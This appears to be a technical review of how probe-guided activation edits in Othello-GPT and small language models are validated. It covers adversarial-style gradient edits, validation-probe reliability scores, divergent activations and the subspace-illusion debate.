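In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of two games, usually ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules. In the variant NoMidFlip, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a captured row. In DelFlank, captured discs leave the board, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. The researchers trained linear probes for each game and used the probes for vector edits at all eight layers.

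Edits with the wrong game's probe were nearly as effective as edits with the right one. This is unsurprising for NoMidFlip, because its probe directions have a cosine of about 0.95 with those of ordinary Othello in the early and late layers. For DelFlank the cosine is only about 0.67, so an edit along the ordinary Othello direction moves the activation about 1.1 units perpendicular to the DelFlank direction for every unit along it.

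Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network uses one shared code for the boards of both games. But a roughly correct direction may be enough when the edit is very strong. They acknowledge that editing all eight layers may be excessive and that they did not fully optimise the scale, which they set to 5. Testing smaller scales could help separate these explanations. If the wrong probe needs a much larger scale than the right one, its success is partly due to the strength of the edit.

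A third variant, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the tokens that name the squares. The researchers computed one rotation that maps activations from ordinary games to those from Iago games. They fed the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations at a single layer. The network predicted the matching Iago moves almost perfectly, except when they rotated the last layer's output.

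Another of their experiments used sequences of moves that are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Adding a vector at layer 5 that points from one game's identity to the other's made the network favour moves that fit NoMidFlip, but it hardly changed the probes' readings of the NoMidFlip board. That network's moves depend on both the discs and a separate signal about which game is in progress, so an edit could produce the intended moves by changing something other than the board.

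### What the agreement between edits establishes

The gradient edit can follow a different path through the 512-dimensional activation space in every board position. Nanda and colleagues' vector edit uses fixed probe directions and one adjustable scale, so it has much less room to exploit quirks of the network in individual positions. It gives almost the same error rate, so Li and colleagues' success probably did not depend on such quirks. The vector edit is also evidence that the network encodes squares as "mine" and "yours", which the gradient edit could not provide. If those labels were wrong, adding their directions should not have changed the moves in the right way on both players' turns.

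However, the two edits match only in which moves rank highest, and they may produce that ranking from different activations. Both also rely on probes trained on ordinary games and leave the real move list in the network's input. If either of these shared features distorts the results, comparing the two edits will not reveal it.

Adding a fixed vector is simpler than a gradient edit, but it may push the activation further from its natural range. The steps of a gradient edit shrink once the probe's output matches the target board, whereas a vector edit with a fixed scale adds the same amount whether or not the activation already encodes that board. Additions at successive layers can also accumulate in the residual stream.

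Even a vector edit of moderate size can produce a combination that hardly ever occurs in play. When Black opens at C4, the disc on D4 changes from white to black. With White to move, the network encodes D4 as "yours" and also as captured by the latest move. Changing D4 to white means adding the "mine" direction, which leaves the record of the capture in place unless the "mine" and capture directions happen to overlap. The edited activation then encodes D4 as both "mine" and just captured. In a real game, a disc that has just been captured belongs to the player who captured it, so the player to move can see it as "mine" only if the opponent has just forfeited a turn, which has not happened here. A benchmark that counts legal moves cannot detect this contradiction.

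## Checking edits with separately trained probes

A benchmark of legal moves can't detect a change to the board that doesn't affect which moves are legal. A probe trained separately from the one that guided the edit could detect such a change. Gradient descent changes the activation until the guiding probe outputs the target board, so that output is no evidence that the edit did what the researcher intended.

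### Gradient edits as adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced such examples for image classifiers by optimisation. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for a change $r$ that minimises

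$$c\,|r| + \mathcal{L}(f(x + r), l)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the classifier $f$ becomes more confident in the wrong label. The method worked on every image tested, and people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals.

If we replace the image with an activation, the classifier with a probe and the wrong label with a target board, and drop the first term, we get the loss that Li and colleagues minimised in Othello-GPT. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) edit language models by running standard attack algorithms against probes. They describe the earlier edits by Tucker and colleagues as an attack without a size limit, a description that also fits the Othello edit.

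The simplest of these algorithms comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that changes every number by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down. For an edit towards a target, the step is

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\right)$$

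(Davies and colleagues print a plus sign, but they describe a step that lowers the loss for the target, which needs a minus.)

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why small changes to its inputs are enough to change its output. Moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight $w_i$ raises the weighted sum by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a probe has 512 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, and a weighted sum of −1.28, which gives the target a probability of 0.22. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the sum rises by $0.05 \times 0.1 \times 512 = 2.56$, and the probability becomes 0.78. If the signs of the 512 changes were random, the sum would typically move by only 0.11.

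Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. One such step on each image raised the error rate to 99%, although the added pattern looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

The Othello edit differs from an adversarial image because it also changed the network's moves, which don't appear in the loss. It therefore can't have affected the probe alone, but it could still have changed more than the intended square.

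### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) proposes checking edits with "validation probes", which are separate from the probes that guide the edit and are trained on different data. They are used to measure an edit's completeness, which is how fully it changes the property it targets, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties.

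Both scores use the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\delta(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|$$

Let $\hat{P}$ be the validation probe's probabilities for the targeted property after the edit, and let $P^*$ give probability 1 to the target value. Completeness is

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

which is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the target value.

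For a property that the edit should leave alone, let $P$ be the validation probe's probabilities before the edit and $\hat{P}$ its probabilities afterwards. Selectivity is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}, P)}{m}, \qquad m = \max(1 - \min P,\ \max P)$$

Dividing by $m$, the largest distance the probabilities could have moved, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Canby and colleagues average both scores over all test cases and combine the averages into a reliability score, their harmonic mean:

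$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

For example, in the game where Black opens at C4, a researcher might edit D4 from "yours" to "mine". The figures are invented.

| Square | Validation probe | Mine | Yours | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 (targeted) | after the edit | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| E4 (not targeted) | before the edit | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| E4 (not targeted) | after the edit | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

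Completeness is 0.90. The edit changed the probabilities for E4 by $\frac{1}{2}(0.24 + 0.25 + 0.01) = 0.25$, and $m$ is 0.99, so selectivity is $1 - 0.25/0.99 = 0.75$. Reliability is $2 \times 0.90 \times 0.75 / 1.65 = 0.82$. The probe's most probable answer for E4 is still "yours", so counting misread squares would not reveal this side effect.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

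### The test on BERT

Canby and colleagues tried this on BERT, a model from 2018, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The property they edited was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", which determines the right verb. The number of the noun just before the verb, "keys", should stay the same.

Canby and colleagues used 40% of their Wikipedia sentences to train the probes for editing, another 40% to train the validation probes, and the rest for testing. In ordinary text, whether the subject is singular or plural is correlated with whether a second noun is. In the test sentences with a second noun, that noun was plural about 29% of the time after a plural subject and 14% after a singular one. A probe can therefore use one noun as a clue to the other. The team removed this correlation from the validation probes'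 training data but left it in the editing probes' data, because researchers may not always be able to remove it in realistic settings.

They compared three kinds of edit:

- **Gradient edits** attack a nonlinear probe using FGSM, PGD (here 40 small steps in place of one large one) or AutoAttack (a combination of several attacks).
- **AlterRep** trains a series of linear classifiers and pushes the activation to the target side of each.
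- **Erasure** removes the property without putting another value in its place. INLP is the method Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, and RLACE is a later alternative.

The table gives the scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
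| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient edits mostly changed the subject's number as intended, but they also greatly disturbed the validation probe's reading of the other noun. PGD had lower completeness than FGSM, although it takes 40 steps and FGSM takes one. This may be because more steps fit the edit more closely to quirks of the attacked probe that a separate probe doesn't share.

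The selectivity scores come from a fairly weak probe. It correctly identified whether the second noun was singular or plural 88.4% of the time, but that noun is singular in 81.5% of cases, so always answering "singular" would have done nearly as well. The same probe was used for all the methods, so their ranking is probably sound, but the exact values are less reliable.

The gradient edits were the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The best result overall came from PGD and FGSM in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes the relevant properties nonlinearly in its earlier layers, where the information still has to pass through many nonlinear steps. By the final layer, the information that determines the word has to be linearly readable, so a linear edit is sufficient and a more flexible one mainly adds unintended changes.

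This explanation is plausible, but results from Othello-GPT suggest another. Gradient edits also beat linear ones there when researchers used the labels "black" and "white", but the advantage disappeared once Nanda found better labels. Some of the gradient edits' advantage in BERT's earlier layers may likewise come from using unsuitable labels for the linear probes.

Canby and colleagues also passed the edited final-layer activations to BERT's output step. Without an edit, BERT chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most settings. The gradient edits could do the same, but only when they were larger than the most reliable size, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was worse. An edit can therefore have its greatest effect on the output when it also does the most damage to other information in the activations.

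### Limits on the size of an edit

For gradient edits, $\varepsilon$ controls this trade-off by limiting how much any single number in the activation may change. PGD enforces the limit by moving the activation back inside it whenever a step goes beyond it. Canby and colleagues tried 29 values between 0.005 and 5, and in the final layer all three gradient edits were most reliable at 0.112. Larger values generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity.

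Even with a limit on how much each number can change, an edit can move the activation far. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, and FGSM changes nearly all of them by the full limit $\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.112$ the activation moves a distance of about $0.112 \times \sqrt{768} = 3.1$.

Davies and colleagues chose their limit by trial and error. At 0.3, even random changes made BERT's answers considerably worse. Below 0.1, the edits changed the predictions for only a few test sentences. They settled on 0.1, which suggests that the usable range is narrow.

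Their results also show why selectivity matters. They tested whether BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, use the relation between a thing and its category to complete sentences like "A laser is a … which creates coherent light". They trained probes for this relation and 13 others, such as what a thing is used for. A model that relies on the right relation should change its answers only when that relation is edited. When scored on this from 0 to 1, BERT averaged 0.38 and RoBERTa 0.33, while a model that changed its answers after every edit would score 0.07.

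Davies and colleagues interpret these middling scores as partial competence. But an edit that damages relations it doesn't target would also lower the score, even for a model that uses only the right relation. Davies and colleagues edited the final layer, where Canby and colleagues later measured selectivity of about 0.4 for gradient edits of nearly the same size. Some of the apparent incompetence may therefore come from damage caused by the edits.

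A better way to set the limit is to measure how much the activation changes when the input changes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve did this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) for vectors that make a language model perform a task, such as translating a word into Spanish. They gave the model pairs of prompts, one with correct examples of the task and one with the same examples scrambled, and measured the distance between the two activations. The vector that worked in a Qwen model was 77 times as long as the median distance, and the one in a Llama model was 26 times as long. At those lengths, the vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer. When the researchers shortened the vectors to the median distance, the effect fell below 2%.

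These are vector edits, each from a single task chosen because steering worked well on it. They still show how far a successful edit can exceed any change the model makes by itself. Li and colleagues published no such comparison for Othello-GPT.

### Editing the output directly

More recent work has repeated the comparison on newer models, though still small ones. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, tested edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M using the same collection of sentences as Canby and colleagues, and scored them with validation probes in the same way. They also introduced a method called HDMI that needs no probe to make the edit. It increases the difference between the model's scores for two words. To change a singular subject to a plural one, for example, it maximises

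$$M(h) = \text{score}_{\text{are}}(h) - \text{score}_{\text{is}}(h)$$

where $h$ is the final-layer activation. The table gives the results for subject–verb agreement.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
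| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

(A second table in the paper gives PGD's Pythia scores as 0.54, 0.41 and 0.47. These are identical to its Llama scores, so they are probably a copying error.)

Gradient edits against a probe did much worse than AlterRep on Llama, as they did in BERT's final layer, but better than AlterRep on Pythia. The comparison may be unfair to gradient edits, because they depend heavily on the size limit and Khorasani and colleagues tried only three limits, the smallest of which was 0.5. Activations differ in scale between models, so 0.5 may not be too large for Llama and Pythia. Khorasani and colleagues also edited only the final layer, so their results don't test the finding that gradient edits work best in earlier layers.

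HDMI also had the highest reliability on most of the other grammatical tests. One exception was a test of sentence structure in Llama, where it scored 0.63 and FGSM scored 0.96. Many of the selectivity scores on these tests are exactly 1. The edits were supposed to leave the type of preposition near the verb unchanged, but in sentences without prepositions a probe can always give the same answer, so a perfect score there is probably weak evidence of selectivity.

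In the final layer, HDMI is simpler than the term "gradient-based" suggests. The score for each word is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so the gradient of $M$ is always the difference between two weight vectors, $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$. After $K$ steps of size $\alpha$, the activation is

$$h' = h + K\alpha\,(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

Khorasani and colleagues used 30 steps of size 1, which adds $30(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$ to the activation. This raises the gap between the two scores by $30\,\lVert w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}} \rVert^2$, regardless of what the model represents about the subject.

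This makes HDMI a good tool for controlling behaviour. The researchers also built a version that looks several words ahead. When they used it to change "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", the model wrote "we were upset". But the change in output isn't evidence that the model uses its representation of the subject, because the method would have produced that change anyway.

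Khorasani and colleagues evaluate their edits with validation probes alone. Even those scores are hard to interpret in the final layer. When the model is about to produce "are", the subject is nearly always plural, so a probe can learn to read the subject's number from the model's preference between verbs. HDMI changes that preference, so high completeness may show only that the edit changed the next word, not that it changed anything the model had used to choose it.

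Optimising activations to produce a chosen output can change far more than a verb. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, optimised activations at the start of language models to make the models produce chosen text. Changing one token's activation could determine up to about 100 output tokens exactly, and each of those tokens required control of roughly 16 to 25 numbers in the activation.

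At that rate, 512 numbers would be enough to dictate at least 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which takes about 300 bits. Specifying which of 60 moves are legal takes at most 60 bits. Othello-GPT may be harder to steer than Fort's models, but an optimiser that targeted its moves directly could quite possibly make it produce any list of moves, whether or not the network has an internal board. The Othello result is informative because Li and colleagues left the moves out of the loss.

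### What a separate probe cannot settle

Researchers train validation probes on natural activations, and a probe may be wrong about activations unlike those it was trained on. Canby and colleagues use this to explain why erasure scored so badly. An edit that changes "boy" from singular to plural has a natural counterpart, a real sentence with "boys". But no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probes had never been trained on anything like an erased activation. By the same reasoning, a validation probe's readings would deserve less trust for the half of Li and colleagues' target boards that no game can reach than for the reachable half.

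Separate training data doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to mislead one network often mislead others. Images made for a digit classifier with two layers of 200 units misled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and images made for the smaller network misled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise misled neither. They report that the altered images also transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data. So a gradient edit that misleads the attacked probe may sometimes mislead a validation probe too. But the transfer rates are well below 100%, so a separate probe is still a much better check than the attacked one.

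A validation probe may also read directions that the model hardly uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens in linear regression. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight that a probe gives to one of them is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\text{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the property, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and a second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that is mostly due to chance. Without regularisation, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the second, which is nearly constant in the data. An edit along the second direction then changes the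 probe's reading 20 times as much as an edit of equal size along the first. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights are 0.50 and 0.10.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with probes for a person's year of birth. They took the activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. With an unregularised probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A regularised probe reduced it to 7.1, although it was less accurate at reading the year. A direction optimised for its effect on the model's output reduced the error to 6.4.

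If the unregularised probe had served as a validation probe, it could have given a low completeness score to an edit that the model responds to, or a high score to one that it doesn't respond to. The probes for Othello and grammar are classifiers, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but the risk is similar.

Finally, selectivity covers only the properties that someone has thought to test. Canby and colleagues tested one.

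### What such a check would look like on Othello-GPT

To add validation probes to the Othello benchmarks, researchers could divide a large set of games into three parts: one to train the editing probes, one to train the validation probes and one for testing. The validation probes should include both linear and nonlinear probes, trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", so that they differ as much as possible from the probes Li and colleagues used to make their edits. Researchers could choose the regularisation by testing which probe directions change the model's moves correctly.

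Completeness would be the probability that these probes assign to the new state of the edited square. Selectivity should cover the other 63 squares, the player to move and the discs captured by the last move. Averaging over the squares would hide serious errors. If an edit to A1 completely changes B2 but leaves the other 62 squares alone, average selectivity is still $62/63 \approx 0.98$. Reporting the worst square, or the number of squares that change state, would be better. The colours of neighbouring discs tend to be related, so the validation probes should be trained on positions chosen to weaken that relation, as far as the rules of the game allow.

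The most informative readings would come from layers after the edit. Researchers could edit layer 4 once, let layers 5 and 6 run, and apply the validation probes there. This would show whether the network keeps the new disc or restores the old one, without relying on a probe that any edit was optimized against.

Researchers could also apply the same probes to activations from real games that lead to the reachable target boards, to see what scores to expect when the board is genuine. They could measure the size of an edit against the distance between activations from games whose boards differ in one disc. They could then vary the edit from well below that distance to well above it, recording completeness, selectivity and wrong moves at each size. Running the same test on the vector edit would show whether the two methods, which produce almost equally good moves, also leave the rest of the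 board equally intact.

If the gradient edit produced the right moves only at edit sizes that also changed the state of other squares, its error rate would be low partly because the benchmark doesn't check those squares. If the moves were right but the validation probes still decoded the old disc, then either the probes don't work on edited activations or the later layers use something other than the board that the probes read.

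## How an edit can give the right answer through the wrong mechanism

An edited activation could satisfy every validation probe and lead to the right moves even if the later layers computed those moves in a way they never use in an ordinary game. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied this risk for several common ways of changing activations. They call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set the network produces on natural inputs.

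In their terms, divergence is harmless if it does not affect the conclusion a researcher wants to draw, typically because the later layers do not respond to it. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs) or if it sets up a change in behavior that appears only in other contexts.

### Two natural activations can combine into an unnatural one

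Activation patching replaces an activation, or part of it, with one recorded on another input. Grant and colleagues use a disc to prove that the result can be unnatural, even though every number in it comes from a real run.

Suppose that the natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take two of them, $c + u$ and $c + v$, where $u$ and $v$ have length at most $r$. Keep the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other:

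$$\hat{h} = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \lVert \hat{h} - c \rVert = \sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$$

If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, both originals lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched activation is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the combination is new.

They also prove that the only convex shape without this problem is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. Features in a trained network are rarely that independent, so patching enough pairs will almost certainly produce an activation outside the natural set.

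In Othello-GPT, an edit can create such a combination by coding a disc as both "mine" and just captured. Half of Li and colleagues' target boards can't be reached in any game, and edits toward those boards are meant to produce activations that diverge from the ones games produce. If the network encodes boards correctly in ordinary play, no game produces an activation that encodes an impossible board, so for these edits we can only ask whether the divergence matters.

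### When a departure changes nothing

Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h + \delta) = Wh + W\delta = Wh$$

and the layer's output stays the same however large $\delta$ is. The changes with this property form the null space of $W$. Othello-GPT's final linear map turns 512 numbers into 60 scores, so its null space has at least 452 dimensions. An edit to the input of that map could move a long way in those directions without affecting any move.

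Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything that happens after the edit. If $\psi$ is the function that the remaining layers compute and $X$ is a set of natural activations, a change $\delta$ is in the behavioral null space when

$$\psi(x + \delta) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

For example, suppose one coordinate is 1 when another feature is low and 3 when that feature is high, and later layers use only the coordinate's sign. Patching in the value 1 when the other feature is high creates a combination that otherwise never occurs, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

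Even a divergence that leaves a layer's output unchanged can mislead someone making a claim about what each weight contributes to that output. For example, if a layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, adding 5 to both numbers leaves the result the same but changes the individual contributions.

### A hidden pathway worked by hand

Consider a network that computes its output from two numbers:

$$y = x_1 + 5\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

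On natural inputs, $x_2$ is always below 1, so the second term is zero and the output is $x_1$. Someone who watched the network only on these inputs would have no reason to suspect that the second term exists.

At $(-1, 0.1)$ the output is $-1$. Moving the activation to $(-1, 1.5)$ changes the output to $-1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. The sign flips even though $x_1$, the variable the network really uses, stays the same. A researcher who checked only the sign would count the edit as a success.

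A gradient edit through a probe can end up in the same region. Suppose $x_1$ is always $-1$ or $1$ on natural inputs and $x_2$ stays between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A linear probe that computes $x_1 + x_2$ always gets the sign of $x_1$ right on these inputs, even though its weight on $x_2$ is useless. Gradient descent through this probe raises both numbers equally. The table compares the results of three edits.

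| Activation | $x_1$ | Hidden term | Output | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $(-1, 0.1)$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Only $x_1$ changed, $(1, 0.1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Only $x_2$ changed, $(-1, 1.5)$ | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient edit, $(-0.05, 1.05)$ | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

After the gradient edit, the probe and the output both have the intended sign, but $x_1$ is still negative. The output's sign is right only by luck, because the probe's loss does not favour pathways that push the output the right way. If the hidden term had a weight of $-5$ instead of $5$, the output would be $-0.3$ and the edit would have failed.

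Grant and colleagues built an example of mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations. Their small network computes a score by summing three hidden units and assigns the input to class A if the score is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and adding the mean difference to either class B activation makes the network assign it to class A. In one case the edit works through a hidden pathway, because the whole score comes from a unit that is zero on every natural input. In the other it works through an ordinary unit, one that is also active for natural members of class A.

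They then moved the edited activation to the nearest point between the natural class A activations. The silent unit switched off and the class no longer flipped, which they take as confirmation that the divergence had caused the flip. The test is less conclusive than that, because the nearest point is the midpoint between the two natural class A activations. The network gives it a score of zero, so it does not count as class A either. The same step also undoes the flip that used an ordinary unit. So a success is not necessarily false just because it disappears when someone moves the activation back towards natural ones.

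### Changes that stay dormant until the context shifts

An edit may also look right in the contexts where someone tests it and go wrong elsewhere. To show this, Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to their network, and a context value $c$ that comes from elsewhere in the input. After the edit that switches on the silent unit, the scores are

$$A = 0.25, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = c - 0.5$$

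and ties go to A. The network chooses A, as intended, as long as $c$ is at most 0.75, and C when it is higher. With natural activations the silent unit adds nothing, the score for C is $c - 1$, and C never wins until $c$ exceeds 1.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited network gives an answer that no natural activation would produce. A researcher who tested the edit only with $c$ near zero would see nothing wrong.

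Grant and colleagues point out that ruling out such changes would require testing every context, which is not feasible. They recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and testing edits in varied contexts.

Li and colleagues tested edits on 2,000 board positions with different surrounding discs, so the context did vary in that respect. But they scored only the next move, and an oddity in the edited activation might have an effect only when later tokens attend to it.

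### How far common methods diverge

Grant and colleagues tested whether divergence is common in practice by measuring it for three methods in large language models. They applied mean-difference patching and sparse autoencoders to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and distributed alignment search (DAS) to a model with 7 billion parameters. DAS trains a change of coordinates so that swapping some coordinates between two inputs produces the output that a hypothesis predicts.

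Each changed activation was paired with the natural activation it was supposed to match. The earth mover's distance between the two sets is roughly the average distance that points must travel to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than a baseline computed between natural activations.

The autoencoder result is the most surprising because the autoencoder was only meant to reconstruct each activation, yet its reconstructions differed measurably from natural activations. Mean-difference patching is closest to the vector edits on Othello-GPT, since both add a fixed direction.

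Grant and colleagues stress that these distances do not show that the methods are invalid. The distances cannot indicate whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious. The experiments also did not include Othello-GPT or gradient edits through a probe.

### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS. For each edit, they take natural activations from inputs where the variables already have the values that the edit should produce, and average them into a target $h_{CL}$. The penalty for an edited activation $\hat{h}$ is

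$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

and the total loss is $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{DAS}$ measures how far the model's output is from the intended one. In the language model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering the share of edits that produced the intended output.

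They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions that matter for the output. They generated artificial activations with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to sort them into ten classes. Training DAS with the penalty alone instead of the usual loss reduced the distance along the two features from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9% with the penalty and 99.7% with the usual loss.

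The penalty also helped when the change of coordinates was trained on four classes and tested on four others. Over 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. But the runs used three different losses, so the choice of loss may explain some of this relationship.

The penalty reduces all divergence, including the harmless kind, but doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways. Even a small divergence can be unsafe. If natural values of $x_2$ reached 0.99 in the example worked by hand, an edit would need to go only slightly further to reach the threshold. Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* and found that distance from natural activations poorly predicted which successful edits relied on those pathways.

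Grant and colleagues suggest a more direct test: isolate the part of an edited activation that diverges from its nearest natural neighbours, then add it to other natural activations. If their outputs stay the same, the divergence counts as harmless. The test can miss dormant changes, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to identify harmful divergence for every claim.

Researchers could add a similar penalty to the Othello edits by using activations from real games that lead to the target board as $h_{CL}$, but only for boards that legal play can reach.

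### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way in which a successful patch can mislead. They studied patches along a single direction $v$ of length 1, which copy only the coordinate along $v$ from a source activation $h_s$:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Such a patch can change the output only if the coordinate differs between the two inputs and moving along $v$ affects later layers. A direction with both properties may still not carry the information the model uses. $v$ may combine two unrelated directions: a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but does not affect later layers, and a dormant direction, which would change the output but hardly varies on natural inputs.

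Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The input number reaches the output through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is zero for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been replaced. But the patch left $h_3$ at 1 and instead used the difference in $h_1$ to make $h_2$ nonzero.

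Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name, such as "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to". The model should predict "Anna", and it partly relies on the order in which the names first appear. They used DAS to find a direction for this order in a feed-forward layer (MLP) that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream.

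They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the relevant later components. The table gives the average fall in the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one, and the share of predictions that switched to the wrong name. A fall above 100% means that the log-odds favoured the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in preference | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
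| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a sizeable effect, but patching the whole activation, which contains that direction, slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers also eliminated most of the effect. Neither happened in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found effective directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that training gave the layer a role in the task.

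### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the geometry behind the effect will be common, but deny that it is an illusion "in any useful sense". Natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a direction the model really uses will usually contain an ignored part.

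They illustrate this with the copying network. The direction of $h_3$, which carries the number, is $(0, 0, 1)$. Moving along $(0, -1, 2)$ doesn't change the output, because $2 \times (-1) + 2 = 0$. Removing the part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching from 5 into 1 with this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. By that measure, the correct direction would count as illusory.

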